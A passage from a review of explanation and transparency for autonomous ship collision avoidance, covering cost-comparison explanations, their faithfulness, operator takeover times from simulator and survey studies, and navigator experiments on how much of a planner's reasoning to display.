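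Adding a condition and planning again also lets an operator ask more kinds of questions. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, describes the same technique with the condition taken from the user's question. Jose and colleagues' foils have to come from the planner's existing candidates. An operator might ask why the ship doesn't turn 20 degrees now and another 20 in five minutes, but a planner with one fixed course change never scored that path. Replanning could answer the question, but it would take more computing time during an encounter.

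### Weights the operator may not share

Each cost contains a weight that somebody chose. Johansen and colleagues say that choosing these parameters is critically important and involves economic, ethical and legal considerations beyond the COLREGs. They tuned their planner to prefer changing course to reducing speed where the hazard is similar, and note that tuning takes time because the parameters are not fully independent.

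The choice between the two starboard turns is close. If the shipping company weighted course deviation 25% more heavily, the 45-degree turn would have a total penalty of 9.5 and the 30-degree turn 9.3, so the planner would choose the 30-degree turn. The choice of starboard over port is much less sensitive to the weights, because the penalty for breaking the rule could fall from 10 to almost 1 before the port turn did as well. A display could report this margin in a few words, such as "close call" or "clear", so that an operator with limited time could look harder at the close ones.

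A figure can also include weights that its label doesn't mention. In the 2016 planner, the penalty for a course change grows with the square of the angle, and it is higher for a turn to port than for an equal turn to starboard because the COLREGs favour starboard turns. The invented figures also weight port turns more heavily. With equal weights, the 30-degree port turn would have a deviation penalty of 2.7, not 4, and the loss from turning to starboard instead would be 3.3, not 2. The number labelled "course deviation" therefore includes part of the legal preference for starboard, and an explanation that copies the label will understate how far the ship is going out of its way.

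Some judgements take the form of thresholds. Johansen and colleagues' planner applies the rule penalty only when the other ship comes within a set distance. In one of their simulated head-on encounters, the ship turned to port because the planner treated the COLREGs as not applying at that distance and the port side offered a shorter path clear of shallow water. A master who thinks the rules apply at that distance would object, but could do so from the explanation only if it showed the threshold, which is not one of the seven costs.

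People can use a trade-off explanation to detect such a mismatch, at least in an easier setting. Sukkerd and colleagues gave 99 online workers a list of prices, such as a dollar for each second of travel, and asked whether the robot's plan was the best one at those prices. About half also saw the explanations with alternatives, and their odds of answering correctly were 3.8 times those of the others. When the robot had planned with different priorities, a typical participant's chance of being right, estimated from the fitted model, was about 44% without explanations and 75% with them. Much of this improvement came from the alternatives, because a participant with a price list and a calculator only had to notice that one of them was cheaper. Remote operators would find this comparison harder because they have no agreed price for a degree of course deviation.

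### Where the words drift from the numbers

An explanation is faithful if it describes the calculation that produced the manoeuvre. Jose and colleagues call their method post-hoc because the software writes the explanation after the planner has finished. But the software uses cost values that the planner recorded while scoring the paths, so it selects the reason faithfully, although its translation into navigators' units is less faithful.

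Collision risk is the clearest case. In Johansen and colleagues' formula, the risk from another ship at distance *d* and time *t* from now is

*R* = (1 / *t*) × (*d*_safe / *d*)⁴

if *d* is within the safe distance *d*_safe, and zero otherwise. (The exponents are their typical values.) The planner multiplies *R* by a term that grows with the square of the ships' relative speed. So the cost depends on distance, time and speed, while the operator sees only a distance. Compare a pass at 0.8 miles in ten minutes with one at 0.9 miles in six minutes, at the same relative speed and at the closest point. The first scores about 4% lower, because the later event counts for less. The software would then report an improvement in CPA and print a distance that is worse than the foil's. An operator would reasonably take that for a fault.

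The 2016 formula also counts only the worst combination of collision risk and rule breach, for one ship at one moment. In an encounter with three vessels, the second most dangerous one may therefore not affect the total, and a breakdown of the total would then leave it out. An operator could read a faithful explanation of the turn without learning that the planner had scored the path as if that vessel were not there.

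### Errors that no comparison of costs reveals

All of these costs are calculated from tracks of detected vessels, which give each vessel's position and velocity. Tengesdal, Brekke and Johansen (2020), in *On Collision Risk Assessment for Autonomous Ships Using Scenario-Based MPC*, point out that a vessel's state and intent are both uncertain in these tracks. Jose and colleagues gave their planner the exact positions of the other vessels and programmed those vessels to travel in straight lines, so their prototype never had to explain a manoeuvre based on an inaccurate track.

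Suppose that the undetected fishing boat from the crossing encounter lies to starboard in the head-on one. If the software had detected the boat, the collision risk of the starboard turn might be 20 and its total 26, so the software would choose the port turn, whose total is 17. Because it has not detected the boat, it uses the figures in the table and tells the operator that a port turn would breach Rule 14. The full list of gains and losses would also leave out the danger from the boat, since it is based on the same incomplete data.

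Smaller tracking errors are easier to handle. Johansen and colleagues reran one difficult crossing with each vessel's speed shifted by 1 metre a second (about 2 knots) and its bearing by 3 degrees, in both directions. The planner then behaved more cautiously and stopped the ship to let the others pass. An explanation could use the same reruns to tell the operator whether the turn is still the best choice if the tracks are slightly wrong. This method addresses errors in the position and speed of known vessels, but it can't account for vessels the sensors failed to detect.

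### Explanations from importance scores, copied controllers and rules

Software can also explain a manoeuvre without comparing costs, and for some controllers it has to. These other methods differ in how much detail they can give and how closely they match the computation that produced the manoeuvre.

| Method | What the operator gets | How deep it can go | Does it reflect the real computation? |
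|---|---|---|---|
| Cost comparison | Gains and losses against a foil | Every cost, but nothing earlier than the tracks | Yes for the scores, loosely once the software turns them into distances |
| Feature-importance scores | How strongly each factor counted | A ranking, with no rule or alternative | Only as well as the method that estimates them |
| Linear model tree | Importance scores from a simpler copy of the controller | All the controller's inputs at one moment | Approximately |
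| Rule trace | The rule applied and the conditions that made it apply | Back to how the software classified the encounter | Yes, if the planner uses the same test |

Feature-importance scores contain very little of the reasoning behind a manoeuvre. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed seafarers and nautical students using pictures of encounters with importance scores for speed and rudder. A high rudder score indicates that steering mattered more than slowing down. It leaves out any duty to give way, the passing distance and the effect of acting differently, so the operator has nothing to check against the chart. The researchers drew the scores to fit the correct decision rather than taking them from a planner, which is a common way to test a display before the software exists. The survey can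 therefore show how people react to such scores, but not whether real ones would be accurate. Respondents themselves raised the risk of bad input from failed sensors and from jammed or faked satellite positions.

Linear model trees produce real scores for a controller that has no costs to read. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, applied them to a neural network that had learned to dock a simulated vessel in Trondheim harbour. From nine inputs, such as the distance to the berth and the nearest obstacle, the network sets the force and angle of the vessel's thrusters. The researchers recorded what it did from hundreds of starting points and fitted a decision tree to those records. The tree sorts each situation by yes-or-no thresholds until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, which holds a simple linear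 formula for each thruster command. The importance of input *i* is its share of that formula:

*I*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ |*w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ|

where *x* is the value of an input and *w* its weight in the leaf. If distance, speed and obstacle contribute 6, −3 and 1 to a command, their scores are 60%, −30% and 10%.

These scores describe the tree, which only imitates the network. The best version had 312 leaves and differed from the network by about 1% to 2% of each command's range on average, but small errors can add up over a docking. When the researchers let the trees steer, the trees failed from some starting points where the network succeeded. Gjærum and colleagues note that if a tree steered well enough to replace the network, its scores would be exactly right, because they would describe the actual controller. An earlier version, in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear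 model trees* (2022), was also an imperfect copy but was fast enough to run alongside the network in real time.

These explanations are also limited in depth. Nobody on watch will read all 312 leaves of the tree, although a person could in principle follow it. The scores are calculated only from the formula in the final leaf and ignore the thresholds that led to it, although those thresholds may be the real reason for the command. Where a leaf holds a constant, every score is zero and there is no explanation. For operators, Gjærum and colleagues merge the nine inputs into four groups (distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading) and add up the sizes of the scores over all the thruster commands. The display is then quick to read, but without plus and minus signs it shows only that the obstacle affected the commands, not in which direction. The network was also trained without the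 COLREGs, so no explanation of it could include a duty to give way.

A rule trace records which rule the software applied and which conditions it found to be true. Johansen and colleagues' planner could supply one. It registers a breach of Rule 14 when another vessel is close, is head-on, and would be on the starboard side. An operator could check each condition if the display read "vessel within rule distance, nearly opposite course, port turn would put it to starboard". This would explain more of the decision than a rule number alone, and it would be faithful to the planner's calculation because the planner uses the same conditions to set the penalty. Zhang and colleagues recommend displays that trace COLREGs rules.

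Separate software can also check the rules while the ship sails. *Staying on Spec* (2026) monitors COLREGs encounters using rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. Such a monitor can confirm that a turn was lawful, but if the planner works differently, the monitor's trace only checks the outcome and doesn't give the reason for it. The monitor and the planner may also classify the encounter differently. *Staying on Spec* treats an approach as head-on if it comes from within 10 degrees of the bow, while the 2016 planner lets the designer choose that angle. If the designer chose 20 degrees, the planner would treat a ship approaching from 15 degrees to port on an opposite course as head-on and would have to turn to starboard. Under the monitor's narrower definition, the encounter would not be head-on, and the autonomous ship might have to hold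 its course. An operator could find this disagreement if the trace showed the angle, but not if it showed only "Rule 14".

The COLREGs can also impose conflicting duties when several ships meet. An autonomous ship may have to hold its course for a vessel that is overtaking it and also turn to starboard for one that is crossing. The rules put avoiding a collision first, but they do not say which of the two duties should yield. A planner with weighted costs chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total cost. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) criticise this approach in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* because it obscures the priorities and because changing one weight can alter the ship's behaviour unpredictably.

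Their planner uses a ranking of legal concerns instead. The ranking can be partial, so two duties may have no order between them. Whenever the ship breaks a rule, the software can certify either that a conflicting duty of higher or unranked priority forced the breach, or that no available manoeuvre would have satisfied the rule. Lercher and colleagues tested this on seven encounters with two to four vessels and could certify every breach. For an operator, such a certificate could be as short as "holding course for the overtaking ship conflicts with giving way to the crossing ship". This accurately reflects how the planner decided and shows what the ship gave up, without using weights. But if the law leaves the two duties unranked, the legal ranking cannot explain why the ship kept one and broke the other. The choice then depends on preferences that the manufacturer or owner added, and the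 operator would have to see those too.

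## How much time operators have: takeover simulations and captains' recollections

Software that has already scored its options can produce a long comparison almost as easily as a short reason, so the operator's time is the main constraint. In that time, the operator has to notice the problem, work out what the traffic is doing, read the explanation, check it and give a command. Simulator experiments have measured parts of this in seconds, while captains recalling real emergencies put it at minutes.

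### Twenty seconds or sixty in a canal

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) asked 32 people to supervise simulated vessels. Each person dealt with a handover and then a takeover. The researchers varied the participants' background (navigator or gamer), monitoring time (5 or 30 minutes), number of vessels (one or three), time to act (20 or 60 seconds) and whether a decision support system was available. People did worse with three vessels, with less time to act and without the support system. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. Monitoring for longer bored people but had only minor effects on their performance.

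*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed figures from the same experiment. The vessel was a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, the 8.4-metre Trondheim canal ferry, moving at 3 knots. Sixteen participants held navigation licences and sixteen regularly played video games. They watched a map of the canal, a close-up of the water around each ferry, and a main view with the ferry's speed and notifications.

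When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat. Unless the operator took over, the second boat hit the ferry 20 or 60 seconds after the danger began. In some trials the operator saw and heard a takeover request, and in others there was none. This request appears to be what Veitch and colleagues call decision support.

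| Time before collision | Ferries | Takeover request | Took over before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | One or three | With or without | 100% |
| 20 seconds | One | Yes | 100% |
| 20 seconds | One | No | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three | Yes | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three | No | 0% |

These percentages are rough because 32 people did two interventions each, which gives at most eight trials on average for each combination of time, ferries and request. The direction of the effects is clearer than their size. The evidence for an effect was strongest for available time (p < 0.0001), followed by the request (p = 0.007) and the number of ferries (p = 0.035).

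The experiment compared a request with no request, not a short reason with a long one, so the rise from 0% to 75% probably came from drawing attention to the right ferry. An explanation of what the ferry was doing might not have helped. For example, "Stopping for approaching boat" would have been true but would have left out the second boat.

Taking over before the collision is also a low bar. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if both boats were still farther away than the combined length of the ferry and a boat, about 15 metres. In their statistical model, 69% of takeovers were adequate with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. Everyone who had 60 seconds took over before the collision, but nearly a third did so with a boat already too close. They did worse at steering afterwards, keeping both boats beyond that distance in only a quarter to a third of trials even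 with 60 seconds.

Operators need very different amounts of time for a small ferry in a canal and a cargo ship at sea, and Cheng and colleagues say that other vessels and waterways call for other time limits. The 20-second result applies to short crossings like this one. An operator reading 200 words a minute would spend 18 of the 20 seconds on a 60-word message.

### Supervising several ships

Operators with three ferries had to switch the main view between them, work out which one was in trouble and then steer it. They also had fifteen other boats to watch, while operators with one ferry had fewer than ten. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more ferries from that of heavier traffic.

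In Cheng and colleagues' model, the chance of taking over too late is 31% with three ferries, averaged over both time limits and over trials with and without the request. With one ferry, it is about 6%, calculated from the percentages in the table. All of that difference comes from the 20-second trials, since nobody who had a minute was late, however many ferries they had. A company that wants one person to watch more ships might do better by giving that person more warning than by shortening the messages.

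Zhang and colleagues describe a more ambitious proposal for sea-going ships, the "six-ships concept", in which one operator supervises up to six vessels in open water with little traffic and spends about 10 minutes an hour on each. They doubt it would work, because operators have difficulty monitoring even one uncrewed vessel with current displays.

Arithmetic supports the doubt. If the operator checks the ships in a fixed order, each one goes unwatched for 50 minutes at a time. Suppose a danger begins at a random moment and leaves six minutes to act. The operator will be watching that ship already, or will get to it in time, in (10 + 6) / 60 of cases, or 27%. In the other 73%, the operator depends on an alert and will not have looked at that ship's traffic for some time when it comes.

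### Catching up after looking away

van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, measured what looking away costs. Their 22 participants, aged 18 to 28 and new to the task, supervised a simulated dynamic positioning system, which uses a vessel's thrusters to hold it over a fixed point. They monitored nine values, such as wind strength and thruster power. When an alarm sounded, they chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel, using rules that stayed available throughout. In half the scenarios, an unrelated task occupied them for about two minutes before the alarm.

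Correct responses took 25.1 seconds on average after the two-minute interruption and 14.7 seconds without it. The task had nine numbers and a written rule for each combination. A remote operator returning to a ship after most of an hour has to identify moving vessels and has no written rule for each situation, so 25 seconds is probably optimistic.

The researchers also tested an aid that added transparency but no explanation: an arrow beside any value that had risen or fallen significantly. After an interruption, the arrows raised the share of correct responses from 58% to 78% and cut the response time from 26.4 to 23.9 seconds. The same people got no benefit from the arrows when they had been watching all along. Their accuracy was 80% without the arrows and 70% with them, a difference that could easily be chance, and they reported slightly more effort with the arrows.

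The gain in accuracy is more interesting than the 2.5 seconds saved. An aid that hardly speeds people up can still be worth having if it restores something they have lost. The same aid can be useless to a colleague who never lost it, which is a reason to give backup and passive operators different displays. However, all 22 participants were novices, and experienced operators may already know where to look.

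### What captains remember

Captains leave the bridge to a junior officer for much of the voyage, and when the officer calls, they have to come up, understand the problem and take charge. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, used this as a stand-in for taking over an autonomous ship, reasoning that the ship has been running without the captain's involvement until the call. Their online questionnaire was completed by 47 qualified masters.

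The captains estimated that they need an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. Nine of them gave 5 minutes for emergencies, and the highest estimates reached 10. A system designed around the average would therefore give many captains too little time. The correlation between experience and the estimates was almost exactly zero.

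Wróbel and colleagues also asked masters about their most stressful and most recent events. In the most stressful one, the masters recalled taking 3.1 of the 8.1 minutes available, which left about five minutes to decide and act. In the most recent one, they took 3.2 of 10.3 minutes, so they were hardly any quicker when they had less time. The researchers suggest that a caller has no time to explain everything, so the captain hurries to the bridge and finds out there how urgent the situation is. If so, captains already receive explanations in stages, with a few words over the phone and the rest in front of the radar.

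Rating the information they received on arrival during the most stressful event, 27 of 37 masters called the officer's handover effective and one called it ineffective. For the bridge's alarms and automated messages, the counts were 18 and 11. Much of the gap may arise because an officer can answer questions and mention something odd that no alarm covers. Alarms on today's bridges are designed mainly to attract attention, not to explain a proposed turn. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that longer automated messages would work better.

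The three-minute figure has errors in both directions. It includes the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console doesn't have to make. But a captain on the bridge can look out of the window and question the officer, and a remote operator can do neither. The figure also relies on captains' memories of rare and frightening events. Three minutes is a reasonable planning figure for an operator who was busy with another ship, but only because there is no better one.

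### A time budget in open water

Suppose two ships approach each other at a combined 24 knots, and the last useful manoeuvre has to begin when they are 1.5 nautical miles apart. If the warning comes at a distance of *D* miles, the operator has

*T* = 60 × (*D* − 1.5) / 24 minutes

Assuming the ship needs 1.5 miles to turn clear, a warning at 4 miles leaves the operator 6.25 minutes before the turn must begin, and a warning at 2 miles leaves 1.25 minutes. A slow-turning ship would need more distance. If it needed 2 miles, the operator would have 5 minutes after the earlier warning and no time after the later one.

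Reading takes little of this time. At 200 words a minute, slower than the 240 assumed for the crossing encounter, an operator reads 60 words in 18 seconds and 15 words in 4.5. Catching up takes longer, with estimates ranging from the students' 25 seconds to the captains' 3 minutes. The students' figure includes choosing a response, so it slightly overstates the time needed to catch up.

| Warning at | Time available | Left after 25 s of catching up and 15 / 60 words | Left after 3 min of catching up and 15 / 60 words |
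|---|---|---|---|
| 4 miles | 6 min 15 s | 5 min 46 s / 5 min 32 s | 3 min 11 s / 2 min 57 s |
| 3 miles | 3 min 45 s | 3 min 16 s / 3 min 2 s | 41 s / 27 s |
| 2 miles | 1 min 15 s | 46 s / 32 s | None / none |

The 45 extra words take 13.5 seconds, during which the ships close by 0.09 miles, or about 170 metres. In the three minutes the operator spends catching up, they close by 1.2 miles. When time is short, a designer will therefore gain far more by warning the operator earlier or helping them catch up faster than by cutting words.

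Operators need more time if they also check the message against the chart. If each statement takes 20 seconds to check, and the short message has one such statement and the long one has four, reading and checking take about 25 seconds for the short message and 98 for the long one. When the warning comes at 3 miles and the operator spends three minutes catching up, 45 seconds remain, which is enough for only the short message. A warning at 4 miles leaves enough time for either.

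Two simultaneous alerts are harder to handle. If two ships raise an alert at 4 miles and the operator needs three minutes to catch up on each, dealing with the first takes almost three and a half minutes, even with the short message. That leaves less than three minutes for the second, which isn't enough to finish catching up. If catching up takes 25 seconds per ship, the operator has time to read both long messages and handle both ships. In this example, the length of the explanation doesn't change the outcome in either case.

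Time pressure alone therefore rules out much less than people who argue for short messages assume. An operator can't use a 60-word message when a collision is 20 seconds away. When the warning comes too late for the operator to catch up, informed approval is impossible, and a short reason is no better than a long one because the operator has no picture of the traffic to check it against. In a fairly narrow range between those cases, such as the 3-mile warning, an operator can check one reason but not four. The earlier crossing encounter is well outside that range, since the ship could wait ten minutes to turn and still pass at more than a mile.

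### Letting the ship buy time

A ship that turns unless the operator objects has to announce the turn early enough for the operator to check it. To give two minutes' notice of a turn at 1.5 miles, it would have to announce the turn at 2.3 miles. An operator who catches up on the situation in 25 seconds could then read a 60-word explanation and have 77 seconds left to check it and object, or 17 seconds with one minute's notice. An operator who needs three minutes to catch up would still be working out the traffic when the ship began to turn. That would do no harm if the turn was right, but if it was wrong, the human safeguard would have failed, however good the explanation was.

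*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), which deals with AI models that recognise hazards in camera images, recommends that the ship take a cautious fallback action to buy time, and that the display help the operator understand the situation between the alert and the override. The obvious fallback is to slow down. If each ship is making 12 knots and the autonomous one drops to 6 at a distance of 4 miles, the operator has 8.3 minutes instead of 6.25. Slowing at 2 miles gains only 25 seconds. Both figures leave out the time a ship takes to lose speed, so there may be no gain at 2 miles.

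Slowing down isn't always safe either. A stand-on vessel is supposed to keep its speed, and in Cheng and colleagues' canal study, the ferry's cautious stop for one boat put it in front of another. An operator who takes over after a fallback needs to know what the ship has already done. Neither of the invented messages for the crossing encounter includes this.

The fallback matters most if the data link fails, because then no messages or commands get through. In a study of remote navigation on inland waterways, the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN treats total loss of the connection as a critical risk and concludes that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. Three 2024 conference papers by Shyshova and colleagues, listed on the University of Duisburg-Essen's page *Dipl.-Ing.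 Matthias Tenzer*, are about how long people on such vessels need to prepare for a takeover.

### Earlier warnings bring more false alarms

Warning operators at 10 miles would give them two and a half more minutes for each extra mile, but predictions are less accurate further ahead. A small error in another ship's speed or course causes a steadily growing error in its predicted position.

Suppose the company wants ships to pass at least one mile apart, and the system's estimate of the other ship's sideways speed has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1 knot. The typical error in the predicted passing distance is then 0.1 miles at six minutes before the closest approach and 0.3 miles at eighteen minutes. If the errors are normally distributed and a ship will actually pass at 1.3 miles, the system will wrongly predict a pass of less than a mile about 0.1% of the time at six minutes and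 16% of the time at eighteen. It will wrongly predict a safe pass just as often for a ship that will actually pass at 0.7 miles, so earlier predictions also miss more real dangers.

Better sensors would reduce those errors, but they can't show what another crew is about to do. Many ships that seem to be heading for a close pass in 18 minutes will give way in good time, so an early alert about one of them may be correct as a prediction but turn out to be unnecessary.

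Unnecessary alerts use up the time that early warnings are supposed to provide. In a hypothetical four-hour watch over several ships, five encounters need the operator. Late warnings produce ten alerts, five of them unnecessary, while early warnings produce 50, 45 of them unnecessary. If the operator needs three minutes to catch up at each alert and 98 seconds to read and check a long message, the late warnings take 46 minutes of the watch and the early ones take 232 of its 240 minutes. With short messages, the early warnings still take 170 minutes.

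These numbers are invented, and three minutes is probably too long for someone who handled an alert about the same ship a few minutes before. Still, warning operators early enough to read a long explanation in one encounter may make it impossible for them to read one in every encounter. An operator could instead read the short reason every time and open the comparison only when the reason looks doubtful. However, this would miss bad proposals whose short reasons look sound, such as those made when the system has failed to detect a boat.

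## Experiments with navigators on how much of the system's reasoning to show

If operators see a short reason first, they have to recognise when it is not enough. Four experiments with students and officers trained to work on a ship's bridge give some idea of what navigators can work out for themselves and what extra reasoning adds. The simplest display showed only a route on a chart, and the most detailed showed the manoeuvre alongside two alternatives.

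### A route with no stated reason

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, gave only a proposed route to seven final-year deck-officer students, all with at least two years at sea. They told the students that they were in charge of eight ships from a remote operation centre, and knew where each ship was but not what was happening around it.

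When a ship needed a decision, a red flag signalled the student to go to its bridge, a full simulator with radar, two electronic charts and a 120-degree view. The student then had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre. The autopilot followed the proposed route unless the student intervened.

Each student dealt with eight encounters taken from real traffic around a ferry crossing in a Norwegian fjord. An experienced navigator, not a collision avoidance system, had chosen the display's routes in advance. In four of the eight encounters, the students should preferably have done something other than take the chosen route, although it would not have caused a collision.

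The students could often work out the missing reason themselves. In interviews, they called the solutions self-explanatory once they had looked at the traffic and thought about the collision rules. That makes sense for cases like the earlier crossing encounter. When a route bends to starboard and passes behind the other ship, an operator who knows the rules can infer that the system has detected that ship and is giving way, so a written explanation adds little. But navigators infer the reason they would have had themselves, which may not be the system's. If the system were turning to avoid a false radar echo, and a crossing ship happened to be there too, the route would look just as sensible.

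With several ships, this kind of inference became much less reliable. Five of the seven students said that the suggestions were much harder to understand when more than one ship was involved, and almost all of them mentioned the same encounter, in which two ships approached from starboard. They thought that the suggested route turned to port and passed ahead of both ships, but it passed behind the first and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. A nine-word message, "astern of first ship, then port to clear second", could have corrected the mistake. The message would not have improved the route, which was one of the four poor ones, but the students would have been judging the right plan.

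Afterwards the students marked their opinions on scales, which the researchers converted to percentages:

| Question | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the system? | 60% | 20–88% |
| How comfortable would you be relying on it for critical decisions? | 44% | 16–75% |
| How easy was it to understand how it arrived at its suggestion? | 59% | 21–78% |
| How important is it to understand its reasoning? | 87% | 65–100% |
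| How well do you understand how it builds its picture of the situation? | 40% | 11–69% |

All seven students faced the same eight encounters, so the wide range in their accuracy ratings has more to do with the students than with the system. Those who felt they understood the system better also tended to rate it as more accurate. The correlation between the two ratings is about 0.89, or 0.79 without the student who gave the lowest mark on both. Seven people are too few for a general rule, and either rating could have influenced the other. Half the suggested routes were poor, so a student who felt comfortable with the system's reasoning and rated it highly had not necessarily noticed its weaknesses. Two of the seven said that none of the suggestions had been misleading.

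Zhang and colleagues find in their review that explanations improve understanding more consistently than trust, and that the effect on trust also depends on how reliable and predictable the system is. That is reassuring if it means people can understand a system and still doubt it. Ratings like the students' cannot show whether they do, because they measure only how much people think they understand.

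When the researchers asked how to improve the display, all seven students wanted to fast-forward the encounter to see how the manoeuvre would turn out. Four wanted to see the collision rule the system was using and its justification for the manoeuvre. Three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several manoeuvres in order of priority. Another proposal was to offer two animations on request, one with the suggested manoeuvre and one with no action, to show without words why the ship should turn rather than carry on.

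Demand for explanations of trade-offs was much lower. The closest request was for a ranked list of manoeuvres, which need not include each option's drawbacks. Marking the ships that the system has considered, however, could show that it has not detected the fishing boat. All seven students also wanted to know how the system builds its picture of the situation, which they felt they understood least.

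### Adding the reasoning

Everyone in that trial saw the same route with no reason given, so it cannot show what a stated reason would have added. van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues compared displays directly in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. They asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity.

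Navigators saw the system at four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input parameters. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) sets out the scheme behind these levels. Like the team's layered radar display, the scheme starts with the plan and adds the reasoning behind it.

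| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness overall | Better | Worse |
| Level 2 awareness (understanding) | Better, enough to cancel the effect of complexity | Worse without that help |
| Mental workload | No increase | Worse |
| Time to understand the decisions and planned actions | Longer when the display included the reasoning | Longer |

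The workload result agrees with the military experiments in Bhaskara's review, where participants also reported no extra workload. These findings count against the simplest argument for short messages, which is that showing people more of the system's reasoning overloads them.

The time result supports a more careful version of that case. A person who can read at a comfortable pace may spend longer on a display without finding it harder work, but an operator with 45 seconds left has to hurry or skip something. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care when using these principles in time-critical applications. The doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, sums up the results as effects on awareness and task performance but not on workload. Awareness improved, but navigators took longer.

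Showing the system's reasoning improved navigators' understanding most in complex traffic, where they were already slower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator needs 35 seconds to grasp a plan in complex traffic and that displaying the reasoning adds 10 seconds. The total of 45 seconds would use all the time left in the earlier example, where the warning came at 3 miles and the operator took three minutes to catch up, leaving none to check the plan.

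Some of the gain in understanding is close to automatic, because people who can see the system's reasoning will be better at reporting it. A harder test is whether they can tell when the reasoning is wrong. To do that, they must first be able to interpret the system's output, and the experiment gives good evidence about interpretation, from a larger group of navigators than the students' trial had.

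The result is also better evidence about causal depth than about trade-offs, because the display design that van de Merwe and colleagues drew up before the experiment showed no rejected manoeuvres. If reasons without alternatives already slow people down, a written comparison of two routes probably slows them down more, but this experiment can't show how much more.

### Showing what happens next

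The students mainly wanted to see what would happen next, and later work gave navigators something similar. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen and colleagues built transparency layers from labels, diagrams and simulations, and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured satisfaction and situation awareness, the latter by freezing the simulation and asking participants what was going on.

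Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3, the projection of what comes next, but awareness did not improve evenly across the three levels. In *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, a talk on this line of research, Madsen (2024) calls the system's projection the most important element and lists better level 3 awareness and performance with the layers among the conclusions.

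A projection offers transparency more than explanation, much like the shortcut Chen and colleagues suggested for urgent situations. Navigators seem to like having it, but caution is needed because every projection assumes something about how the other ships will move. An animation that moves them in straight lines looks equally convincing whether they are about to hold their course or turn. The 57-word message at least includes that assumption in its last sentence.

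Madsen and colleagues also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making after they introduced the layers. Madsen's talk includes refraining from intervention "when necessary" among its conclusions, and a supervisor should leave a plan alone if it is sound. Fewer interventions could therefore mean better judgement, or they could mean that supervisors are letting bad plans through. The finding also does not show whether long explanations make people more passive than short ones, since the tendency followed the introduction of several kinds of layer.

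### Setting the manoeuvre beside its alternatives

The trial in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* came closer to explaining trade-offs. The map showed the planned path, the original path and one alternative, with dots spaced along them according to speed. It also showed where the other vessels were predicted to go. A table gave the course and speed for each path, and text boxes gave the one-line reasons. The officers could see how far the planned and alternative paths strayed from the original, even though the text listed no drawbacks.

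Four mariners took part. All held or had held management-level certificates, which masters and chief mates are required to have. In sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, each watched four videos of encounters in calm conditions on a ferry route, imagined supervising the system, and wrote down whether to accept or decline its manoeuvre.

| Encounters | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Two encounters with a single ship (one head-on, one crossing) | 8 of 8 | None |
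| Two ships, both head-on | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Two crossing ships, one to give way to and one that should give way | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The three refusals in the double head-on encounter are the most informative result. The officers wanted to contact the other vessels and then take a different manoeuvre that breaks a collision rule. Nothing suggests that they had misunderstood the system. They were considering an option that the planner lacked, since none of its candidate manoeuvres includes calling another ship on the radio. No software explanation based on those candidates' costs, short or long, could have answered "why not call them first?". The useful information would have been the other ships' intentions, which the planner also lacked.

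One experienced officer accepted the manoeuvre and said that the comparison with the alternative had helped with the decision. The same display left three others unpersuaded, which is about what one would expect if the disagreement was over seamanship.

Jose and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are valuable in complex encounters and often unnecessary in simple ones. The officers' remarks suggest the same, but there are very few of them. One officer "didn't pay much attention to the explanations" in the first encounter because the drawn path was enough. Another thought that explanations could be useful with several ships and shorten reaction times.

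The officers gave favourable ratings to the usefulness of the explanations and of having an alternative to look at. They were less sure that they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. The interface lacked the standard radar plotting tools, full electronic chart and live camera picture that a navigator would normally expect, so their doubt may have come from those gaps as much as from the explanations.

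The evidence on workload is weaker still. The questionnaire covered how the explanations affected the ability to react quickly, and Jose and colleagues interpret the answers as a sign of higher workload, probably from processing more information. They cite van de Merwe's experiment with 34 navigators, who took longer when the display included the reasoning but did not have a higher workload.

Three of the four officers wanted to choose which alternative the system displayed. One suggested that the system could offer a first option for the operator to replace. Another thought alternatives with reduced speed were unnecessary, because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other unless they have to. That officer would have had little use for the 57-word message about the crossing encounter, since most of it is about slowing to 8 knots. The officers asked instead for alternatives with different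 passing distances and different times to the closest approach.

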